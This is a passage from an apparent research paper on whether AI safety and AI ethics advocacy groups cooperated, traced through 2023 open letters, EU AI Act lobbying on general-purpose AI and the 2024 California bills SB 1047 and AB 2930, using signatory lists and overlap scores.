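The interest account concerns who would control the new political agenda. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the pause letter promoted priorities and a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. *Measuring the Machine* records accusations that prominent signatories of the 2023 safety letters wanted to shut out competitors, and quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calling the extinction statement "openly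 regulatory interference".

These suspicions are more plausible for the extinction statement than for the pause letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which didn't commit them to any action. None of them is among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, which called for a halt to their most advanced work. A company that lagged behind OpenAI might have welcomed a chance to catch up, but that can't explain why thousands of academics signed the letter.

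The ethics camp had interests too. Politicians were looking for experts on AI, and the FAccT statement asked them to base policy on "years of research" done by the researchers who wrote it. The summit attendees warned against treating a narrow section of the industry as the leading experts. Much like Gieryn's scientists, both groups had a sincere case and stood to gain authority if it prevailed. Under the rule for signing, an open letter with no bill attached offers mostly organisational gain. A group may gain more of this from its own letter than from signing someone else's, so interests could have kept the camps apart even if they did not dislike each other.

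We could learn more from the private invitations than from the published letters. Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it released the pause letter. The letters don't show whether it approached Gebru or her co-authors, or whether it would have changed the text to win them over. If it offered to drop the call for a halt and the language about digital minds, and they still refused, identity would be a much stronger explanation. If it never asked them, their absence from the original list is better evidence of the institute's choices than of theirs.

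## The EU AI Act

While the camps were exchanging open letters in 2023, both were also lobbying on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each prepared their own version, and the three institutions then settled the text in closed negotiations called trilogues.

The Commission's draft regulated AI mainly according to its use. A system for screening job applicants would count as high-risk, but one for writing poetry would not. This left a gap for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the EU term for models that can serve many tasks and be built into many products. A model with no particular use couldn't be high-risk, so its developer would avoid most of the obligations. Safety and ethics campaigners both wanted to close the gap, and some of them worked on it together for a time.

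### Safety groups on the fundamental-rights statements

On 30 November 2021, 115 organisations asked EU legislators to put fundamental rights first in the Act. Ten groups drafted their statement, including the campaign group Access Now, the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works (2021) and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations. The 115 organisations wanted to ban AI that identifies people in public spaces, infers their emotions, predicts crimes or assesses whether migrants pose a risk. They also wanted anyone using a high-risk system to publish an assessment of its effects on people's rights.

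AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists one safety group, the Future of Life Institute, among its signatories. Most of its demands had little to do with catastrophic risk. One exception was a mechanism for updating the Act's risk categories, which would matter to an organisation that expected AI to advance quickly.

In July 2023, as the trilogues were getting under way, 150 organisations issued a second statement, according to ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* (2023). The full list of signatories in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* includes no safety group. Yet the signatories now asked for "a clear set of obligations" for GPAI providers, which the main demands of the 2021 statement had not covered. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for such obligations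 for more than a year, so the second statement matched its aims more closely than the first.

The institute evidently had enough staff to read the statement, because it published its own position paper on the trilogues that same month. The identity account predicts this kind of silence about the statement. But we don't know whether anyone asked the institute to sign, and it may have thought its own paper was enough.

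EDRi and Access Now are digital-rights organisations, so they count as generalists under the rules in the first section, although their demands on the Act were typical of the ethics camp. AlgorithmWatch, which helped draft both statements, is easier to classify as an ethics group because it concentrates on automated decisions. The Future of Life Institute therefore appeared alongside at least one ethics group in 2021, however we label the digital-rights organisations.

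### The joint letter of 2022

Between the two statements, the Future of Life Institute and eight of the rights groups wrote a joint letter with The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) asked members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to impose obligations on GPAI providers before their systems reached the market. The rights groups included EDRi, Access Now, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Polish foundation Panoptykon. All eight signed both the 2021 and 2023 statements, while the institute signed only the first.

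Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) names the Future of Life Institute as the publisher of the joint letter, parts of which closely follow the institute's earlier work. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) had pointed out that one language system could support several hundred applications, from chatbots to spam bots. The letter contains nearly the same sentence and repeats the institute's examples of harm, such as extremist content, bias against Muslims and the disclosure of personal data.

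The letter is good evidence that the identity penalty was small for these eight groups in October 2022. It had only ten signatories, so nobody could overlook the Future of Life Institute's name, and the text the rights groups endorsed drew on the institute's work. The letter is weaker evidence about the ethics camp as a whole, because AlgorithmWatch did not sign and most of the eight groups were generalists.

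Shared beliefs can explain the letter too. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, and it ends with a warning about "manipulative, biased or discriminatory systems". The institute had made its case in terms that the rights groups already accepted. In its May paper, it had borrowed an argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, which said that exempting developers would leave the businesses using their systems with the whole burden of complying.

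The institute and the rights groups may also have traded support, as the interest account predicts. The institute endorsed the rights groups' priorities in November 2021, and eight of those groups endorsed its priority eleven months later. However, there is no evidence of an agreement, and the rights groups had their own reasons to want GPAI covered.

### The April 2023 brief

The institute's critics published the next important document on GPAI, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Kak, West, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), in April 2023, within two weeks of the Stochastic Parrots reply to the pause letter. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute, and Alex Hanna worked at DAIR with Timnit Gebru, a co-author. Maximilian Gahntz represented the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet. West told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts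 Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that discussions had begun before ChatGPT was launched, so the project didn't begin as a response to the pause letter.

Kak and colleagues argued that some risks are part of a model before anyone builds a product with it. A model may have memorised phone numbers or medical documents, or absorbed prejudices from its training data. A company that adapts the model often can't inspect that data. They therefore wanted regulation to cover the whole product cycle, from collecting data to using the finished system.

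They also objected to an exemption in the Council's draft for developers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer could use such a disclaimer to shift responsibility to its customers. Finally, they warned against relying on narrow tests, since a facial-recognition system might be accurate on average and still perform much worse for racial minorities.

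Three months later, Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute made many of the same demands in *AI Act Trilogue* (2023). The table compares it with the April brief.

| Subject | Kak and colleagues, April 2023 | Brakel and Uuk, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of GPAI | Broad, with the Council's version as a good model | Broad, combining the Council's and Parliament's versions |
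| Stage of regulation | The whole product cycle, including data collection and development | Most responsibility on the original developer, with checks throughout the system's life |
| Legal disclaimers | Developers can't use them to give up responsibility | Developers can't use them to avoid regulation |
| Testing | Broad scrutiny, with no reliance on narrow benchmarks | Assessment by an outside body instead of the developer |
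| Checks on customers | No such demand | Developers must check how customers use their systems |
| Outside participation | Civil society and independent researchers help set standards | A new AI Office consults civil society about planned releases |

The two sides agreed on the first three subjects and made compatible demands on testing and participation. They agreed more than the pause letter and the Stochastic Parrots reply had, mainly because neither side was asking for a halt to training.

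Some of the wording is similar as well. Kak and colleagues wanted companies to answer for "the data they use and design choices they make". The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, published that November, states that "data and design choices made at the model level" affect a system's safety throughout its life. Both sides called the disclaimer a loophole. These phrases are common in technology policy, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone copied. But a legislator who received both documents would have read much the same request in both.

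Their reasons were less alike. Kak and colleagues wanted a broad definition partly so that the law wouldn't overlook unglamorous systems, such as statistical models that can be adapted to allocate welfare benefits. Brakel and Uuk wanted it to cover future systems able to plan ahead or create dangerous chemicals. Brakel and Uuk also discussed discrimination, along with the risk that AI would help small groups make biological weapons. Supporting the same rule for such different reasons is close to what Stix and Maas proposed.

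Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were another potential source of conflict. The Future of Life Institute's definition covered them explicitly. In Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), Gahntz asked for lighter obligations on open-source developers, depending on their capabilities and how they released their models. Mozilla develops open-source software, but Gahntz said the foundation wasn't seeking an exemption for its own commercial activities. A joint campaign would have had to agree on how to regulate open-source models or leave the issue out.

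### Who signed the brief

The signatures complicate the idea that the two camps wouldn't appear together after the pause letter. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed the same brief as Gebru, less than seven weeks before his centre released the extinction statement. Six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, four from The Future Society, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also signed.

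These people had probably read the demands and agreed with them. The ethics researchers who led the project seem to have accepted them as allies, since they published the brief with those names on it. The brief is therefore stronger evidence of cooperation than the shared names on the FAccT statement.

But all nine institutional signatories were ethics, rights or academic bodies, or civil-society groups outside the safety camp. They included AI Now, DAIR, AlgorithmWatch and Data & Society. The safety researchers signed only as individuals. An individual can sign without consulting a board or a funder, so interests might explain why the safety researchers' organisations did not sign. The organisers may also have asked only the individuals.

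Nobody from the Future of Life Institute signed, although the brief contained several of the institute's demands. Gebru had just accused the institute of following a dangerous ideology. If identity explains the institute's absence, it seems to have kept out only this organisation, not everyone in the safety camp. A dispute about the pause letter would explain that at least as well as a general reluctance to work with people concerned about extinction.

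The organisers were keen to distinguish their approach. Mark Surman, the Mozilla Foundation's president, cited Gebru in the foundation's announcement when he urged people to focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype".

### Parliament's reply to the pause letter

That same month, twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter. They represented five political groups, from the Greens to the conservatives, and included the two MEPs leading work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", the large models on which other companies build applications, and called for an international summit on AI.

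Both campaigns had reason to welcome this reply. The Future of Life Institute had drawn the MEPs' attention to the speed of AI development, and the rules the MEPs promised were closer to the April brief's recommendations. When Gahntz wrote to them in August, he reminded them of their promise and the brief, and thanked them for including foundation models in Parliament's version of the Act.

It is hard to say which campaign had more influence. The Council had already added GPAI provisions in 2022, and Parliament was considering its own before either document appeared. The MEPs mentioned only the pause letter, but that may be because it was far more famous. The episode does show that legislators could accept part of the safety camp's argument without its most drastic demand, which left room for both camps to support the resulting text.

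### The attempt to exempt foundation models

That text came under threat in November 2023. Parliament and the Spanish government, which was chairing the Council, wanted stricter rules for the most powerful foundation models, including tests before release and outside audits afterwards. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes how France, Germany and Italy blocked the negotiations on 10 November. Under pressure from the European AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

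Agence Europe reported that under the three governments' plan, companies would publish technical information about their models, including the results of studies on bias, and would have some leeway over sanctions. Both camps stood to lose rules they had been requesting for at least seven months, so if interests explain coalitions, the two camps should have campaigned together.

The campaigners mostly wrote separately:

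- The Future of Life Institute published its own criticism of the proposal.
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, and other academics, mostly in ethics and law, signed AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), addressed to the leaders of the three countries.
- The Italian digital-rights group Hermes Center and five other non-profits wrote to their own government and parliament.
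- Amnesty International (2023), which belonged to a coalition led by EDRi, issued a statement against the three governments' position.

No safety group signed the AI4People letter or joined the Italian one. Bareis also mentions a letter that AI experts sent to the German government on 28 November, but doesn't identify the signatories, so people from both camps may have signed it.

The arguments were again similar enough that either side could have signed the other's text without changing its position much. The Future of Life Institute objected that codes of conduct provide no clear way to detect or remedy violations, and Floridi and his co-signatories asked who would monitor the codes and how. The institute also warned that biased training data would lead to discrimination whatever customers did, while Floridi's group listed threats to national security alongside bias and privacy violations.

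Under the test set out earlier, this counts against the interest account if the camps could easily have coordinated. Some of them had coordinated a year before. But the governments' position became public less than a month before the deal, which left little time to coordinate, and separate letters may have been normal in Brussels, since Mahoney found formal coalitions much rarer there. Several letters from different kinds of organisation may also have made the opposition look broader than a single joint letter would have.

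The rights groups were also campaigning for limits on the use of AI in policing, migration and national security. Twelve of them had asked Benifei and Tudorache for these limits on 23 October, in Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023). Even in its statement about the three governments, Amnesty International asked for transparency about how police and migration authorities use AI. The Future of Life Institute's criticism didn't discuss these subjects. If each group was concentrating on the clauses it cared about most, that could explain why they campaigned separately, without any dislike between them.

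The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* reported that the agreement kept obligations for general-purpose models despite the start-ups' lobbying. The two campaigns had successfully defended the same provisions without merging, so they may have concluded that they didn't need a closer alliance.

### Two studies of the groups' beliefs

In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Lisa Sophie Fenner, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, analysed civil society groups' policy and campaign documents on the AI Act. She found that established digital-rights groups in Brussels emphasised fundamental rights, while newer groups specialising in AI campaigned to reduce existential risk. She attributes this split to institutional, organisational and financial factors.

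This is closest to the interest account. A digital-rights group may have members who expect it to oppose surveillance, lawyers who specialise in privacy and donors who pay for that work. A new AI group can choose its staff and subjects without those commitments. The two groups would concentrate on different parts of the same law even if they got on well.

But differences in funding may themselves result from differences in belief, since a donor who fears extinction will look for a group that shares this fear. Fenner also explains which issues groups emphasised rather than whom they would work with. The October 2022 letter crossed the divide she describes, and the Future of Life Institute's submissions discussed discrimination as well as weapons. The groups did differ, but more in their general message than in their demands on GPAI.

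In his Leiden University master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, David Lake (2026) looked for groups with similar beliefs at an earlier stage. He used 326 of the 440 position papers that companies, campaigners, public bodies and others submitted to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. He used a set of rules to search each sentence for phrases associated with subjects such as fundamental rights, innovation and human oversight. He then used a clustering method to sort the papers into six groups with similar profiles.

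The clusters cut across types of organisation. NGOs supplied 43.5% of the papers in the cluster most concerned with rights, while academic institutions and businesses supplied about 14.5% each. The largest cluster, on technical governance, included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities. Lake concluded that an organisation's type was a poor guide to its beliefs, as the advocacy coalition framework predicts.

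The thesis is weaker evidence about the AI camps than this result suggests. None of its categories covered catastrophic risk, so the method couldn't have detected a safety cluster. Its classification rules identified only about 9% of sentences as expressing a belief. Lake chose the number of clusters himself, although using five produced similar results, and he warns that the clusters are not alliances. The consultation also took place in 2020, before the camps' public quarrel.

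Lake also found that the final Act corresponded more closely to beliefs about oversight and regulatory design than to broad ethical or strategic claims. He suggests that EU institutions filter out ideas that are hard to turn into enforceable rules. If he is right, campaigners have good reason to express their concerns as obligations on particular companies. An ethics group and a safety group could then write similar submissions even if they disagreed about almost everything else. The similar wording on GPAI is therefore better evidence that the camps could support the same clauses than that their beliefs had converged.

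### The Code of Practice

The AI Act became law in 2024, but it left many details of the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay of about two months, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the legal obligations would apply from 2 August.

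On 25 June, while companies were lobbying to weaken the code, more than 40 people and organisations wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu, Stuart Russell and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) among them. Hinton and Russell are prominent in the safety camp, while CAIDP had signed the 2021 fundamental-rights statement.

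The signatories raised concerns from both camps. They objected that the March draft had made assessments of risks to fundamental rights optional. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* also quotes their complaint that developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". One signatory, ALLAI president Catelijne Muller, mentioned discrimination, mass surveillance and physical safety as reasons for regulation in ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks*.

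This was a joint response to a common threat, as the interest account predicts. But several of the best-known signatories had already worked across the two camps. Russell, Acemoglu and CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute had borrowed ALLAI's argument about GPAI in 2022. The joint letter shows that these people and organisations could still work together, but it is weaker evidence that those who had kept apart in 2023 had changed their minds.

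Disagreements about AI's capabilities continued. That November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning the following year, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They said she had relied on marketing by technology executives. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had signed the 2022 letter with the Future of Life Institute, published their request.

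### The AI Omnibus

The Commission's AI Omnibus proposed amending the Act, officially to simplify it, but critics said the changes went much further. In the first half of 2026, before the trilogue, 40 organisations used Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* to call on EU legislators to reject the proposal.

The signatories objected to a plan to stop requiring providers to register in a public database if they had decided that their systems weren't high-risk despite falling into a high-risk category. Parliament and the Council had restored the requirement in their versions, but with less information in the database. The signatories also complained that the changes would make it harder for bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documents from companies and public institutions.

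Six of the eight rights groups from the October 2022 letter signed, but no safety groups did, including the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society. Most of the letter concerned high-risk uses rather than general-purpose models, so safety groups had less to gain from it than from the GPAI campaign. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence of an identity penalty.

The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. On this narrower issue, a different set of organisations opposed a proposal that would have required separate AI rules for each kind of product, with no deadline for writing them. ALLAI's *AI Act should keep its horizontal scope* lists the proposal's opponents, including ALLAI, AlgorithmWatch, The Future Society and the testing companies TÜV and Dekra.

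The testing companies had a commercial interest, because rules that require outside assessment create work for them. They resemble Yandle's bootleggers, and the non-profits resemble his Baptists. The companies' interest doesn't make the non-profits' concern about safety and fundamental rights less sincere, but the comparison shows how a specific clause can attract supporters with little else in common.

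The table shows which organisations signed each document. "Individuals" means that people from the organisation signed but the organisation didn't.

| Organisation | Rights statement, 2021 | GPAI letter, 2022 | GPAI brief, April 2023 | Rights statement, July 2023 | Letter to reject the Omnibus | Letter on product rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
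| Access Now | Yes | Yes | Individuals | Yes | Yes | No |
| EDRi | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The Future Society | No | Yes | Individuals | No | No | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute signed both documents that came before the pause letter and none of the four that came after it. That timing fits the identity account, but the belief account can also explain it, because the pause letter made the institute's view of AI much more visible. The institute's own choices may also have changed as it became better known and needed partners less.

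AlgorithmWatch signed both Omnibus letters, joining The Future Society on the product rules and the rights groups in rejecting the whole proposal. The letters overlapped, because the 40 organisations behind the broader one also criticised changes to the product rules, but signatories of the narrower one didn't have to oppose the rest of the Omnibus. That difference in demands is enough to explain why there were two letters.

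## Two California bills in 2024: SB 1047 and AB 2930

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models and was a priority for the safety camp. AB 2930, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, one of the ethics camp's main concerns. Both bills were before the California legislature from February to the end of August 2024, so any organisation that wanted to support both had months to do so.

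Almost nobody backed both bills, although reciprocal support between the camps would have meant safety groups backing AB 2930 and ethics groups backing SB 1047. Hostility between the camps probably explains little of this.

### What each bill required

SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million, and heavily modified versions of those models. The operations threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had needed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

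Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. The developer would then have to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and couldn't release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that an AI system committed on its own. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and couldn't retaliate against whistleblowers.

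Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the discrimination bill, also chaired the committee that held the June hearing on the safety bill, and the committee's amendments made the safety bill stricter in some respects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an earlier version that let developers avoid many of the safeguards if they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities before training began. Bauer-Kahan's committee removed that exemption and required outside audits starting in 2028.

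AB 2930 covered AI tools that made, or substantially influenced, important decisions about people's lives. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 July, lists decisions about housing, jobs, education, financial services and parts of the criminal justice system. Companies that made or used these tools would have to assess them for discrimination every year. If they found a reasonable risk of it, they would have to stop selling or using the tool until they had reduced that risk. People would have a right to know that a tool was being used on them, to get an explanation and to correct wrong data. If a decision was fully automated, they could ask for an alternative where that was technically feasible.

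Neither bill would have done much for the other camp. SB 1047 wouldn't have stopped a biased hiring tool, though its audits and whistleblower protections might have appealed to ethics groups. Bauer-Kahan's committee also quoted TechEquity, a Californian group concerned with technology's effects on workers and tenants, on the principle that developers should have to show their tools do no harm. AB 2930 didn't address catastrophes, but it would have helped establish that developers must assess AI before releasing it. Under the rule for signing, endorsing a bill of such modest value would therefore be more informative than refusing to endorse it.

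### SB 1047's supporters

The committee's June analysis lists 39 supporters. Under the rules in the first section, they divide as follows.

| Kind of supporter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | 13 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research, The Future Society, student groups at Harvard and MIT |
| Mixed | 1 | Encode Justice |
| Generalist groups | 4 | Economic Security California Action, SEIU California, Latino Community Foundation, Indivisible CA StateStrong |
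| Universities | 1 | Chapman University |
| Companies, investors and others | 20 | Elicit, Gladstone AI, Mythos Ventures |

Some of the 20 in the last row are so obscure that their labels are partly guesses. Moving a few of them into the safety row wouldn't change the main result, which is that safety groups and businesses made up about five-sixths of the list. SEIU California represents service workers, and Indivisible is a network of progressive activists. The list included no ethics group unless Encode Justice counts as one.

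EFF and Oakland Privacy took a position of "support if amended". Both are generalists, but their work on surveillance and digital rights brings them closer to the ethics camp than most of the 39. They were evidently willing to appear near a list dominated by safety groups if they got the amendments they wanted.

The start-ups had little to lose from SB 1047. Few could have spent $100 million on training a model, so its restrictions would have fallen on much larger companies. The bill would also have given start-ups access to a public computing cluster. AB 2930 was less attractive to them because it had no exemption for small companies that developed decision tools, although it exempted most employers with fewer than 55 workers from its duties on users of those tools. A start-up could sensibly support SB 1047 and ignore or dislike AB 2930 without having an opinion on the dispute between AI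 safety and AI ethics advocates.

### AB 2930's supporters

AB 2930 had surprising early allies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 16 April, lists only three supporters: Microsoft, the business software company Workday, and Secure Justice, a non-profit that said AI was already harming people. Sixteen other organisations took a "support if amended" position, including TechEquity, Consumer Reports, SEIU California, Oakland Privacy and a trade group for software companies.

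Microsoft wrote that the bill matched its own responsible AI framework and that regulation should focus on the riskiest applications. Workday sells software for managing employees, so the bill would have directly affected its business. Workday called the bill "strong, pragmatic, and thoughtful" and had been promoting model AI legislation in several states. A company in that position may prefer a moderate law it helped shape to a harsher one later.

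A coalition that included TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and SEIU California wanted five changes to AB 2930. It wanted to change a definition that would have let employers escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendation. It also wanted better explanations for workers and consumers, independent auditors, adequate enforcement, and the removal from the bill of tools for managing existing employees, because the harms of those tools went beyond discrimination. Bauer-Kahan offered amendments that responded to the requests about the definition, explanations and enforcement.

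By 2 July the bill's 13 supporters were Secure Justice and 12 of the 16 organisations that had asked for amendments in April. Microsoft and Workday were no longer on the list. The Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed that recent changes had moved several groups from conditional to full support.

This is close to the test in which a bill's content changes but its sponsor doesn't. The groups' positions changed with the bill's text, as the interest account predicts. However, none of the groups had a rivalry with Bauer-Kahan, so identity gave them no reason to oppose her bill. Their behaviour shows that civil-society groups in California read AI bills closely and bargained over them, but not how they would have treated a bill from the safety camp.

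The 13 supporters weren't representative of the ethics camp either. The Center on Race and Digital Justice probably belongs to it, and TechEquity is a borderline case, but most of the others were generalists, such as Legal Aid at Work, Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute and a local branch of the musicians' union. Comparing the two bills therefore partly means comparing the safety camp with Californian civil-rights and consumer groups, which had played little part in the open letters of 2023.

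### How many groups backed both

The only organisation that fully supported both bills was Economic Security California Action, which appears on the June list under the name of its national affiliate, Economic Security Project Action. It is a generalist, so no group from either camp fully supported both bills. The two lists contain 51 different organisations, so the overlap score, the number on both lists divided by the number on either, is 1/51, or 0.02. Because the lists differ in length, the score couldn't have exceeded 0.33. Only one of AB 2930's 13 supporters (8%) also supported SB 1047.

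The table adds some other comparisons. Conditional supporters are those that took the position of "support if amended".

| Who is compared | SB 1047 | AB 2930 | On both | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supporters, June and July | 39 | 13 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Full and conditional supporters, June and April | 41 | 19 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Opponents, June and April | 19 | 28 | 8 | 0.21 |
| Opponents, June and July | 19 | 26 | 1 | 0.02 |
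| Assembly members voting in favour, August and May | 48 | 50 | At least 30 | At least 0.44 |

Counting conditional supporters adds SEIU California and Oakland Privacy to the organisations that backed both bills. SEIU California fully supported SB 1047 and would support AB 2930 if it were amended, while Oakland Privacy wanted amendments to both. These two are also generalists, though if Oakland Privacy is counted as an ethics group, it is one partial case of an ethics group backing both bills.

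The overlap is lower than chance would produce. SB 1047 had 18 supporters, excluding the university and the companies and investors, and AB 2930 had 13. If both sets of supporters had been drawn at random from a pool of 60 active organisations, about four organisations would have supported both bills on average, and the chance of one or none doing so would have been about 4%. The figure of 60 is a guess, but the groups clearly weren't choosing bills at random. They may have been choosing by subject, as advocacy groups routinely do, and that doesn't require them to dislike anyone.

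Support for the two bills overlapped more among legislators than among advocacy groups. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records 48 votes for SB 1047 when the Assembly passed it on 28 August. At least 30 of those members had voted for AB 2930 in May, including Bauer-Kahan herself. Senator Henry Stern, a co-author of SB 1047, voted for AB 2930 in committee. Most of these legislators were Democrats, so party loyalty could explain much of the agreement, but the votes show that politicians didn't regard the bills as alternatives. Legislators also face a vote on every bill that reaches them, whereas advocacy groups choose which bills to get involved in, and that difference alone would produce more overlap among legislators.

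The lists of supporters are incomplete. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, sent a letter supporting SB 1047 but isn't among the 39 supporters listed in June. It also told its readers about AB 2930, which it described as forcing companies to show that their automated decisions weren't biased. Even if it also formally supported AB 2930, the overlap score would be only 0.04.

### The opponents

Business groups were more consistent, at least at first. Eight organisations opposed both AB 2930 in April and SB 1047 in June. They included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

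Business groups' objections would have been hard to satisfy with either kind of law. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". AB 2930 did regulate applications, but a coalition of business groups objected that it wasn't sufficiently limited to high-risk ones. The chamber also said that discrimination occurs with or without AI and that legislators should proceed cautiously. Chamber of Progress warned that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players". AI Now also complains about concentrated power, but it wants stricter regulation.

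The two bills therefore had a common opponent in spring 2024. According to the interest account, that should have brought their supporters together, but the lists contain no sign that it did. However, this was the weaker kind of shared threat, because neither camp stood to lose a protection it already had.

By July, all eight of the shared opponents had disappeared from AB 2930's list of opponents, while hospitals, Google, Verizon and the Consumer Technology Association had joined it. The Consumer Technology Association was the only organisation on the new list that had also opposed SB 1047 outright in June. Bauer-Kahan had meanwhile accepted some of the changes that business wanted, replacing "unjustified" discrimination with "unlawful" discrimination and exempting companies' impact assessments from public-records requests. Those changes may have satisfied the eight, or the eight may have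 left the fight to groups representing particular industries.

Either way, the opponents' overlap score in June and July was 0.02, the same as the supporters'. The supporters' low score is poor evidence of hostility by itself, since the same score wouldn't lead us to think that the Chamber of Commerce and the hospitals were hostile to each other.

Digital-rights groups fit the idea of two opposing camps even less well. EFF offered conditional support for SB 1047 but opposed AB 2930 throughout, arguing that a single set of standards couldn't work for so many kinds of decision. ACLU California Action, a civil-liberties group, also opposed AB 2930 in July. Both groups have long campaigned on the kinds of harm that concern the ethics camp. If camp loyalty had determined EFF's position, we would expect EFF to have been more supportive of AB 2930, which addressed discrimination, than of SB 1047,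 which addressed catastrophes.

Technology companies didn't all back the same camp either. Some ethics advocates suspect that talk of extinction serves the industry, but Microsoft was an early supporter of AB 2930, the discrimination bill. A safety campaigner could have used that support to portray AB 2930 as the industry's bill. Critics could have said the same about SB 1047, the safety bill, after Anthropic later described it as good on balance and Elon Musk praised it.

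### A wider coalition and a veto

SB 1047 attracted many more supporters over the summer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. That day its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, described their coalition in a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It lists the National Organization for Women, Parents Together and five labour organisations: SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. More than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, backed the bill, along with over 70 academics and 120 employees of leading AI companies.

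In June, most of SB 1047's supporters worked on AI. By September, they included people with no professional interest in AI, and the sponsors could present the bill as a popular cause. The sponsors reported that over 4,000 people had called the governor's office. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against harmful practices by large technology companies, had sponsored a petition that gained 7,000 signatures.

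The sponsors' agreement lasted through months of amendments, though they gave different reasons for wanting the law. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned of "catastrophic threats to society". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on a wealthy industry protecting its profits, while Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice spoke of young people inheriting a damaged world. Stix and Maas would call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons.

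The unions' support is harder to explain. SB 1047 didn't restrict the use of AI to replace actors or monitor staff, so union members had no obvious material stake in it beyond everyone's interest in avoiding a catastrophe. The press release doesn't explain the unions' motives. Perhaps they wanted to establish that the state could regulate AI companies at all, or hoped for help with their own bills later. They may also have shared the sponsors' fears.

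No ethics organisation appears among the groups named in September. This fits the identity account, which predicts that groups ally more easily with distant organisations than with a near rival. The safety sponsors had won over ironworkers and film stars but apparently not AI Now. A strategic explanation is that the sponsors were trying to persuade California's Democratic governor, who had more reason to listen to unions and Hollywood than to research institutes. The release also names supporters chosen to impress rather than listing them all, and its list ends with "non-profit organizations, and more".

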